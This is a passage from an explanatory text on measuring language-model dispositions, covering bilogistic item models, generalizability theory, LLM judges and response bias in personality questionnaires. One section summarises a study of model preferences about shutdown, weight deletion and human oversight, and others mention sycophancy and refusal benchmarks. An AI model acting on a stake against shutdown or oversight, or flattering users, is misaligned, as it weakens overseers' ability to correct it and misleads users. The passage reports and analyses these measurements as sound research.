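The two-parameter model for ability is a special case in which the band has no upper limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, too much of the disposition can no longer cause failure, so the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere. Then e^(1/r) approaches 1, the adjusted slope returns to a, and the divisor becomes 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)).

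A drawback of the adjustment is that the slope comes from a formula rather than from data. Halving the half-width from 1 to 0.5 raises the slope from 2.7 to 7.4, and at 0.25 the slope is 55. The model assumes that narrow items separate respondents almost perfectly, which may not be true of real answers. If the band is a single point, r is zero and the formula is undefined, although its limit makes sense, since only a respondent at exactly that point succeeds.

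Describing an item by its midpoint alone is simpler than using a band, but it doesn't distinguish an item that anyone can pass, however biased, from one that requires perfect neutrality, since both can have a midpoint of 0. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared how well bands and midpoints predicted which questions models would answer correctly. On one set of questions, the bands predicted better in all six comparisons, five of them statistically significant, though the differences were small.

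The latent trait θ is estimated by maximum likelihood. A success places θ inside the item's band, but a failure shows only that θ lies above or below it. If a respondent fails an item with a band from −1 to 1, θ = −2 and θ = 2 are equally likely. A success on another item with a band from 0 to 3 then shows that 2 is the better estimate. The estimate therefore depends on the items having different bands and the respondent passing some of them.

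### Twelve models, four dispositions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the model to four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge). They wrote a rubric for each with seven levels from −3 to +3, where 0 is unbiased. GPT-4.1 then used the rubric to assign a band to every item, moving outward from 0 in each direction until it reached a level at which a respondent would probably no longer choose the unbiased option.

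Twelve models answered the items without a system prompt and then under seven system prompts, each setting a different level of the disposition. The +2 prompt for risk aversion, for example, told the model to choose the safe option unless the risky one had more than twice its expected value. Steerability is the correlation between the prompted level and the estimated θ. It was at least 0.9 for 37 of the 48 model-disposition pairs, but only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 for extraversion.

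The lowest correlations were 0.12 for Nemotron and 0.30 for the reasoning version of Qwen 3-4B, both on extraversion, and 0.41 for the same Qwen model on risk aversion. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on extraversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe Nemotron and GPT-4o as resisting the prompts, but their detailed results suggest a problem with the estimates. Under the most introverted prompt, GPT-4o's estimate was 1.44, on the extraverted side, with a standard error of 1.96. Its other six estimates rose steadily from −1.94 to 2.30, and without the outlier the correlation is 0.99. Nemotron's estimate under the same prompt was 2.74, and without it the correlation is about 0.9. Both estimates were probably on the wrong side of the scale, which can happen when failures don't indicate a direction.

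A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model reached the intended level. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its estimates stayed negative, rising only from −1.64 to −0.18. A model's default disposition can also differ greatly from its disposition under supposedly neutral instructions. On risk aversion, Llama 3.2's estimate was −2.79 without a system prompt, which is extremely risk-seeking, and 1.33 with the prompt that asked for no preference. The prompt for maximum risk-seeking produced −0.27, which is far less risk-seeking than the estimate without a prompt.

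The prompts state decision rules, and a model that follows a rule will fail the items where that rule leads to the wrong option. High steerability therefore shows that the items can detect a bias the model has been told to have, but it is weaker evidence that they would detect a bias acquired in training.

The prediction experiments used questions from outside these item sets. The researchers trained a classifier to use ratings of a question's demands on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They then added the question's disposition bands and measured the improvement in AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703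 for models prompted to be diffident, from 0.673 to 0.689 for neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for overconfident ones.

The gains were less consistent on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure dispositions, such as law school admission questions. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.0015, which was not statistically significant. When it was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and prediction improved for ten of the twelve models. The twelve models come from only four families, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. The added information was also the questions' bands, not the models' estimated θ, so the result supports the rubrics more directly than it supports the disposition scores.

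### Dispositions without a correct answer

The bilogistic model gives the probability of success, so every item needs a correct answer. For risk aversion, the correct answer is the option with the highest expected value. This is a substantive choice, because a person who prefers a certain $10 to a 50% chance of $30 is cautious but hasn't made a mistake. For extraversion, each item sets a goal that determines the correct answer. In one item, an assistant has to book a trip quickly and can phone a travel agent, spend hours comparing websites, or wait weeks for a better price. Phoning is correct because it is fastest. The score therefore measures how far a liking or dislike of social contact pulls a model away from the goal, not how sociable the model is when it has no goal.

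Zero on the bilogistic scale is therefore the level that the rubric's writers consider unbiased, rather than the average of a reference group of models, as in the two-parameter MMLU analysis. This is useful for bias or overconfidence, where most people agree on what unbiased behavior is, but harder to justify for tradition or hedonism, where choosing a neutral level is itself a value judgment.

If there is no correct answer, researchers can model the choice itself. The options in the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles have a natural order from safe to risky, so the graded response model can give the probability of each with two thresholds. As risk appetite increases, the probability of choosing the middle option rises and then falls. If both thresholds have the same slope, this curve is the unadjusted bilogistic product multiplied by a constant, 1 − e^(−a(b_u − b_l)). Both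 models therefore describe the middle option in nearly the same way, but the graded response model also records which of the other options a respondent chose. This distinguishes a reckless language model from an overcautious one and makes whether the middle option is best a separate question.

### The October 2026 item battery

Romero and colleagues used the same rubric method for their battery of 28 dispositions, which fall into five groups: survival (such as risk aversion), needs, personality, social influence and values. They describe the ideal band more broadly, as the range in which a respondent shows the desired behavior, such as good performance. Each item still has a stated objective, with one option that serves it, one that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason.

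GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighboring levels. An item that separates −2 from −3, for example, has a band from −2 to +3. Every band in the battery extends to one end of the scale, so each item has only one working boundary within the scale and behaves much like a two-parameter item. This removes most of the ambiguity about direction, because a model that fails the example item probably lies below −2. It also means that the battery doesn't test the bilogistic model's distinguishing feature, which is that a respondent can fail an item in either direction.

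The check on the bands was least successful near zero. Without seeing the intended bands, the judge, GPT-5.1, exactly matched 59.7% of those from −2 to +3 but only 7.7% of those from 0 to +3, which it tended to extend past zero. Many models in the earlier experiments had default dispositions within one unit of zero, so an error of one level in a boundary could change whether such a model appears biased. Exact agreement also varied between dispositions, at 62.1% for cooperativeness and 6.2% for psychopathy. The same rubrics guided both the writing and the judging of the items, so even perfect agreement would not show that the bands are right. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth and expect the rubrics to be validated by how well they predict behavior.

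### Too few respondents to calibrate the items

In conventional testing, psychometricians estimate the location and discrimination of each item from the answers of many people. This is difficult with language models because there are thousands of possible items but often only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu found in simulations that the error in the item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many models.

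Rubrics avoid the problem by setting item parameters before any model takes the test. Researchers have already done this for abilities in the ADeLe battery, which contains 16,108 questions, each rated on 18 kinds of demand. With such ratings, a researcher can estimate θ for a single model, and the estimate doesn't change when other models are added. But the researcher has to trust the rater. An error in a rubric shifts all the items written or rated with it in the same direction, and adding more items won't average it out.

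Response probabilities extract more information from each respondent. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every option. Suppose it gives the keyed option 0.55 on one item and 0.95 on another. At temperature zero, a yes-or-no record shows a 1 for both. Takayama and Shimizu keep the probability q and add the following term to the log-likelihood:

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

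For a yes-or-no answer, q is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one, so both kinds of data can enter the same analysis. In simulations with 100 yes-or-no respondents, adding 50 respondents with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 yes-or-no respondents did. But adding a few yes-or-no respondents to 100 with probabilities increased the error, because the method gave noisy and precise answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how much the probabilities vary between repeated queries. The researchers chose that amount and did not measure it in real models.

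The method assumes that a model's right-or-wrong scores and its probabilities for the correct option have the same expected value. This assumption failed for the 22 models in the MMLU data that had both. Right-or-wrong scores generally gave higher ability estimates, largely because a model that puts 60% on the correct option is scored 1 rather than 0.6. The same problem would arise with dispositions. A model that gives the safe option a probability of 0.6 always chooses it at temperature zero, but only 60% of the time when it samples its answers. Which figure describes its caution depends on how people will use the model. Some models can't supply usable probabilities, because their developers withhold them or because the model reasons before it answers.

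Prompted variants are the easiest way to get more respondents. Seven system prompts turn twelve models into 84 respondents and also cover extreme trait levels that few models reach by default. As with personas, however, the differences between these respondents come mostly from the prompts. An item that mentions risk explicitly may discriminate very well between cautious and reckless prompts in the calibration sample but hardly at all between models in their default state, which is the comparison that matters. Researchers who calibrate items on prompted variants should therefore check that the same parameters also fit unprompted models, even if they have only a few dozen of them.

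## Reliability and generalizability theory

Calibrated items still leave open how much a model's score would change if someone measured it again. Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment of this problem, splits an observed score X into a true score T, which is the average over endless repetitions, and an error e:

X = T + e

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

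reliability = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(e))

If the true scores have a variance of 3 and the errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Nobody can observe a true score, so psychometricians have to estimate this ratio indirectly.

### Alpha, retests and models that repeat themselves

Cronbach's alpha needs only a single administration of a test, because it uses the agreement between the items. For a test of k items,

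α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The three extraversion items in the earlier example each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42. Their total has a variance of 3 + 2 × (0.48 + 0.56 + 0.42) = 5.92, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/5.92) = 0.740. The invented loadings imply a true reliability of 0.745. Alpha is slightly lower because it is a lower bound on reliability, as Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) explain in *Part II* of their discussion of the coefficient. The bound assumes independent errors, and a habit of favoring one answer can violate that assumption and push alpha above the true reliability. Adding items also raises alpha, so forty items that correlate with one another at only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.82.

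Alpha also requires a sample of respondents, because it is calculated from the variance between them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality but did not calculate alpha, because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of language models. Among studies that do calculate it, Ye and colleagues find that alpha often exceeds 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests, while agreement between parallel versions of a test is low. These results are compatible because alpha treats the choice of items as the only source of error, so it does not detect any effect of a prompt used with every item.

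The other classical method is to give the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation equals the reliability if the true scores have stayed the same and the errors are independent. A person who retakes a questionnaire after a month does so in a different mood and after new experiences, whereas a language model that answers again in a fresh chat differs only in the random sampling of its words. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) trained models to answer as synthetic respondents and ran each questionnaire twice at temperature 1. Because of this difference between people and models, it called the correlations between runs, which averaged 0.63 to 0.69, "generative stability" rather than "test-retest reliability".

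At temperature zero even this variation largely disappears, and the retest correlation approaches 1.00 whatever the quality of the test. In an invented example, four models each face ten users who are wrong about something. The researcher considers two wordings of the instructions equally good. The table shows how many times each model gives in at temperature zero.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
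|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Repeating the test with either wording reproduces its column of scores exactly, but the two columns correlate at only 0.60. Model A looks least sycophantic under one wording and model B under the other. A researcher who used only the first wording would not discover this by repeating the test. Reliability concerns whether results would recur under equally acceptable conditions, and exact repetition covers only a small part of those.

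Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero only hides a model's uncertainty. Caching can also hide it. When Anand (2026) sent the same requests repeatedly in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the relay service initially returned a stored copy of the first reply 99.8% of the time, so the noise appeared to be zero.

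Changing the conditions is more informative. Jung and colleagues found acceptable consistency when they reworded items slightly or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt, but much lower consistency when they reversed the order of the answer options, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Generalizability theory step by step

Generalizability theory replaces the single error e with a separate error for each facet, meaning each condition that could have been different. The example has one facet, the wording. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to distinguish. In the example, this is the four models. The researcher must also define the universe of admissible observations, which includes all the conditions that would have been acceptable substitutes for those used.

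Deciding what belongs in that universe takes judgment. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, treats a rewording that adds a scoring criterion as a different instrument. The reliability estimate will be too low if the universe is too broad and too high if it is too narrow.

The next step is to estimate how much variance each source contributes. In the example:

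- The model component is the covariance between the two columns, 1.00.
- The model-by-wording component is the rest of each column's variance, 1.67 − 1.00 = 0.67. It reflects wordings that affect some models more than others.
- The wording component reflects the fact that models give in more often under the second wording. The column averages, 3.5 and 4.5, have a variance of 0.50. The interaction alone would produce 0.67/4 = 0.17 of this, which leaves 0.33.

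Two coefficients follow from these components. The relative coefficient, usually written G, applies when only the comparison between models matters. A wording that raises every model's score equally does no harm to a comparison, so only the interaction counts as error. The absolute coefficient, Φ (phi), applies when the level matters, for instance if a developer won't release a model that gives in more than three times in ten. For an average over n wordings,

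G = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.67/n)

Φ = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.67/n + 0.33/n)

| Wordings averaged | G | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last row gives projected coefficients for a test that nobody has run. Such a projection is called a decision study, and it shows where extra effort would improve reliability.

When a design has several facets, sampling more conditions of one can raise reliability much more than sampling more of another. Kishore simulated language models rating 120 written requests, with the requests as the object of measurement and the prompt, the rating model and the run as facets. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed at 0.93, but G for a single rating was 0.74. Five runs raised G to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

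These figures come from treating the rating models as a random facet, meaning a sample of the models the researcher would accept as raters. If the researcher cares only about these particular raters, the facet is fixed, and their stable disagreements with other possible raters no longer count as error. In Kishore's data, this raises G for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98, but the score then describes only those three models' judgments.

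### Five ways of asking what a model prefers

Some AI companies have begun to ask models about their preferences. Anthropic, for example, committed itself in 2025 to interviewing models before retiring them. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such preferences are coherent, but they had used different questions, outcomes and models. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, therefore asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, free time and human oversight, using five instruments:

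- a choice between two outcomes
- the model's prediction of its own choice
- a ramp on which the model earns points but incurs a cost expressed in numbers, scored by the level at which the model stops
- the same kind of ramp with the cost expressed in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

Hung repeated every measurement five times at temperature 1. The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes. Five models had complete data, and their scores gave these components:

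| Source of variance | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Replicates (residual) | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The model-by-outcome component is the signal, because it captures differences between the models' profiles that persist across instruments. The three-way component captures differences that change with the instrument. With nᵢ instruments and nᵣ replicates,

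G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/nᵢ + 0.3279/(nᵢnᵣ))

With five instruments and five replicates, the coefficient is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. With one of each, it is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051. Repeating a single instrument shrinks only the last term, so a study with one instrument cannot get above 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 0.124, however often it repeats the questions.

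Suppose a researcher can collect only 25 scores per outcome. One instrument with 25 replicates gives a G of 0.12, five instruments with five replicates each give 0.35, and 25 instruments used once each would give 0.57. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five replicates each.

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the model-specific variance depends on the instrument (0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279)). Some dependence would appear even if every instrument measured the same preferences, because the instruments differ in precision. To estimate this, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences that drove its responses to all five instruments. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% in the simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5%, and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left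 out any one instrument, any one model, or the four outcomes least suited to the verbal ramp.

It doesn't follow that a model's ranking of the outcomes is mostly noise. The 0.348 concerns only the ways in which models differ from one another. If the question is how a given model ranks the outcomes, the preferences that all the models share also count as signal, and the instrument-by-outcome component counts as error:

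(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124/5 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

With one instrument and one replicate, the same calculation gives 0.21. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the differences between models, but one instrument is too few to estimate either reliably.

The coefficients vary widely between outcomes. Human oversight had the highest, 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. Four outcomes had a coefficient of zero: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in computing power, the freedom to leave a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. Models can differ a great deal and still produce a zero if they differ in a different way on each instrument. This happened with weight deletion, where the model-by-instrument component was 0.683, the largest for any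 outcome. All of these coefficients come from five models, and chance probably inflated the highest of the 15 estimates somewhat.

The five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardized each model's scores on each instrument. This forced the model, instrument and model-by-instrument components to zero, so the study can't show whether one model accepts all the outcomes more readily than another. The 0.894 means the instruments largely agree on which models place human oversight relatively high among the 15 outcomes, and a model could do that while giving little weight to any of them.

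Hung also excluded three of the eight language models because the analysis of variance requires a score in every cell. Hermes, a model built on Llama, lost 30.4% of its cells, largely because its replies hit the length limit. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and lost 10.4% of its cells, while Llama lost about 1%. Mixed-effects models, which Kishore recommends, can handle missing cells, so Hung could have used them to keep Llama. They wouldn't solve the problem with Claude, whose refusals are not random and may themselves reflect a disposition.

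The data collection took 102 minutes and used one service, one deployment context and no rewordings. Because these conditions were fixed, the coefficients don't account for variation in them, and G for a broader universe could well be lower.

### Safety benchmarks and an interval from 0 to 0.88

Preferences are unusually hard to measure, but reliability is uncertain for ordinary safety benchmarks too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that add reasoning steps or divide a task among several calls to the model. This produced 60,112 scored responses.

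In the reliability analysis, models are the object of measurement, and scaffolds and benchmarks are random facets. Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy results, which left five models. For the average safety score over all four benchmarks and four conditions, G was 0.251. The estimated variance between models was 0.00069, so their true scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The error implied by G has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences the score should detect.

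Most of the error comes from the benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark component makes up 58.8% of the total random variance, so a model's position depends heavily on which kind of safety the benchmark tests. The decision study projects a G of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. If the benchmarks caused all of the error, tripling their number alone would raise G to 0.50, which suggests that the extra scaffolds probably contribute little.

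The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras obtained it by resampling the five models with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating G each time. Each resample contains only 3.4 different models on average, and G depends strongly on which ones they are. G exceeded 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples. Tens of thousands of responses give a precise measurement of each model under each condition, but the variance between models is estimated from only five models. Narrowing the interval would therefore require more models, because adding questions would barely help.

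With an interval this wide, the reliability of the combined safety score is unproven, and a decision to release a model should not depend on that score alone, as Gringras also concludes. The interval doesn't show that the score is unreliable, since the data are also compatible with a G of 0.85. It is also too wide to rank this result below Hung's 0.348, which rests on five models as well. The point estimate is unstable too. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, is 0.37 with a method that keeps the sixth model, and falls to 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

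### Reliability falls when models become alike

The numerator of every reliability coefficient is the variance between respondents, so the coefficient depends on which respondents are tested. If models A and B in the sycophancy example were retired, only C and D would remain. Both average 5, so the estimated model component and G would drop to zero, even though the wordings and the two models' answers were unchanged.

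The same thing happens in larger samples. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that checks answers against ten criteria and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. As the answers varied more in quality, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items rose from 0.01 to 0.68, although the judge's accuracy stayed the same. Anand observed the effect in real systems, each a language model with a particular prompt. Differences between systems accounted for about 4% to 19% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Among ten current frontier models, the share was only 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions.

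A drop in G from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that developers have converged on similar behavior. G can also be misleadingly high if the sample consists of prompted variants, whose scores vary more than those of models in their default state.

For this reason, researchers should report the size of the error alongside G. Anand uses the minimum detectable difference, the gap two systems need before it exceeds the noise at the 95% level:

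1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

In the sycophancy example, the relative error variance is 0.67 with one wording and 0.33 with two, so the minimum detectable difference falls from 2.3 to 1.6 concessions. The gap of 2 concessions between A and C is therefore detectable only with both wordings. The formula for the minimum detectable difference does not include the variance between models, which makes the difference much easier to estimate. In Anand's data, the confidence interval was about 7% either way for the detectable difference but more than 100% for the variance between systems.

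### The judge as a facet

Many tests of disposition ask a model for free text, and another language model then judges whether the text is, for example, sycophantic or unsafe. The judge is a facet because a different model could have filled that role. A study with one judge and one judging prompt holds that facet fixed and cannot estimate its effect. Zhu compared the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 with error-free verdicts on the same answers and got almost identical internal consistency, 0.5223 and 0.5231. The figure mainly reflected the answers and did not measure the judge's reliability.

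Repeating a rating with the same judge doesn't improve reliability much. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored emotional-support conversations and measured noise of 0.095 between runs of one judge, compared with 1.439 between different judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found that individual judges are fairly self-consistent but disagree substantially with each other about what is safe.

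If judges rank the tested systems differently, a single judge puts a ceiling on reliability, just as a single instrument does in Hung's study. With unlimited questions, G approaches

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system by judge))

Anand estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge usually scores. It was 0.600 for a universe of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.798 for the six current judges. A single judge therefore could not reach 0.80 in either case, while five of the current judges would be enough. The ceiling also depends on the task. It rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of rating each separately. In these comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

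Judges also differ in how strict they are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the judge model could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points in a classification task. Differences in leniency that shift every model's score equally don't change the ranking, so the relative coefficient excludes them. The absolute coefficient includes them as error, and a regulator who wants to know how often a model gives unsafe answers can't ignore them either.

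Messing studied this second kind of question with items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average rating, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with eight replications, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

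Judges' errors overlap, like those of the model panels described earlier. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. A bias that all judges share causes no disagreement, so a generalizability analysis includes it in the signal. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated ratings by making every rating model favor longer texts. The combined ratings reached a G of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating, but the bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human ratings with each text's length.

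## Separating a trait from a habit of answering

A model's habit of answering can make its score look reliable even when the score contains little information about the trait. For example, a model that picks high numbers regardless of the statement will probably do so again when retested.

Response bias is a tendency to favor one end of the scale, or one labeled option, whatever the item says. The classic form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. Random noise largely averages out over a long questionnaire because it pushes some answers up and others down, but response bias pushes every answer the same way, so adding more items of the same kind doesn't remove it.

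Socially desirable responding depends on an item's content. A respondent who wants to make a good impression rejects "I worry about things" and endorses "I keep my cool", whereas one with a bias toward high numbers endorses both. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) describes sycophancy as a related tendency in which a model seeks a particular user's approval instead of following broad social norms. A model rating a statement in a fresh chat has no user's opinion to follow, so a habit of answering "5" is not in itself sycophancy.

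### Two kinds of item, two unknowns

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, the 56-model study mentioned earlier, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, bᵢ is the respondent's bias and eᵢⱼ is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to the forward items, F, and the mean raw answer to the reverse items, R, are then

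F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the equations eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's forward mean is 4.2 and its raw reverse mean is 3.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The forward items alone would give a score of 4.2, well above the midpoint, and the reverse items alone would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, well below it.

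If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary average after reversal is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias cancels completely only when p is one half. The neuroticism scale in the study has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, which leaves a tenth of the bias in the score. The model in the example would score 3.3 instead of 3.2.

Sühr and colleagues had already measured the same quantity under the name "agree bias". They subtracted the average of the reverse items, after reversal, from the average of the forward items, which gives F − (6 − R), or 2b. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, the agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b was 0.3 and 0.75. The average among about a million people was close to zero, and GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of them.

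Pairing opposite questions can also change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models yes-or-no questions about legal texts, such as whether they agree that a sentence is a definition and whether they disagree. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward "no", whatever that answer implies about the text, after comparing the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option ("not a definition") in a neutral version of the question. But answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the sentence *is* a definition. A model that responds only to content would answer "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or half the time overall. In Braun's English counts, four of the models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time, so by this test four of the five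 lean toward "yes".

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave the 56 models a 300-item IPIP questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people who had taken it. To find out what drives the differences between respondents, they correlated F with R. Respondents who differ in the trait have forward and reverse means that differ in opposite directions, and those who differ in bias have means that differ in the same direction. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of F and R is therefore σ²(b) − σ²(θ). Apart from noise, each mean has a variance of σ²(b) + σ²(θ), so the correlation is

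ρ = (σ²(b) − σ²(θ)) / (σ²(b) + σ²(θ))

Adding 1 to both sides and halving the result gives the bias share, which is the proportion of the variance between respondents that comes from bias:

σ²(b) / (σ²(b) + σ²(θ)) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. Models and people came out on opposite sides of zero for all five traits:

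| Trait | 56 models | Without constant answerers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

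Five of the models gave the same number for every item, so their forward and reverse means are equal, which raises the correlation. Without these five, the bias share is still about 78% to 87%, although some of the remaining models may give almost the same number every time.

The published confidence intervals treat the 56 models as independent, but they are not. For agreeableness, the trait with the lowest correlation, the interval starts at 0.42. If the 56 models were equivalent to only 27 independent ones, as in the earlier example of model families, the interval would start at about 0.30, and the bias share would still be at least 65%.

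The panel's composition is a more serious limitation. Of its 56 models, 46 are open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and a median size of 7.5 billion, so the results mainly describe small models. The other ten are proprietary: three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Their forward-reverse correlations were also positive, but weaker. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, so Meyer and colleagues rightly treat the results for this group as descriptive.

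Among the open models, bias fell only slightly as parameter count rose. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits and was never statistically significant. Parameter count therefore accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in bias. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness (p = 0.007) and neuroticism (p = 0.028).

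In Meyer and colleagues' data, the median bias of the proprietary models matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. These results don't fully support their conclusion that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. All the models look more biased than the average human profile, but averaging thousands of people cancels biases that point in opposite directions, so few individuals would look as unbiased as that average.

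### Why one-sided scales look reliable

The same model explains why a scale with only forward items can have an excellent Cronbach's alpha. Suppose that across a group of language models the trait has a variance of 0.2, the bias 0.8 and the noise in each answer 1.0. Two items with the same keying then correlate at (0.2 + 0.8)/2.0 = 0.5. Two items with opposite keying correlate at (0.2 − 0.8)/2.0 = −0.3 once the reversed item is rescored. The table compares two ten-item scales given to these language models.

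| | Ten forward items | Five forward, five reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Alpha | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Trait's share of the score variance | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The balanced scale measures the trait much better than the forward-only scale, but its alpha is much lower. The forward-only scale reliably measures mostly response bias.

Meyer and colleagues tested this pattern on 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and behavioral tasks about risk. In the tasks, they classified choices as forward- or reverse-keyed by the label on the risky option, since a model that tends to choose "B" would otherwise look risk-seeking whenever B is the gamble. Among the language models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed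 items but fell below zero on some balanced ones, including −0.52 on one task. In people, the correlation was −0.41, and balanced scales remained consistent.

The pattern held whether or not the models could see earlier items, whether the researchers used generated text or answer probabilities, and whether the options ran in the usual order or the reverse. The correlation ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across ten such conditions, and splitting the panel at the median model size changed it by at most 0.09.

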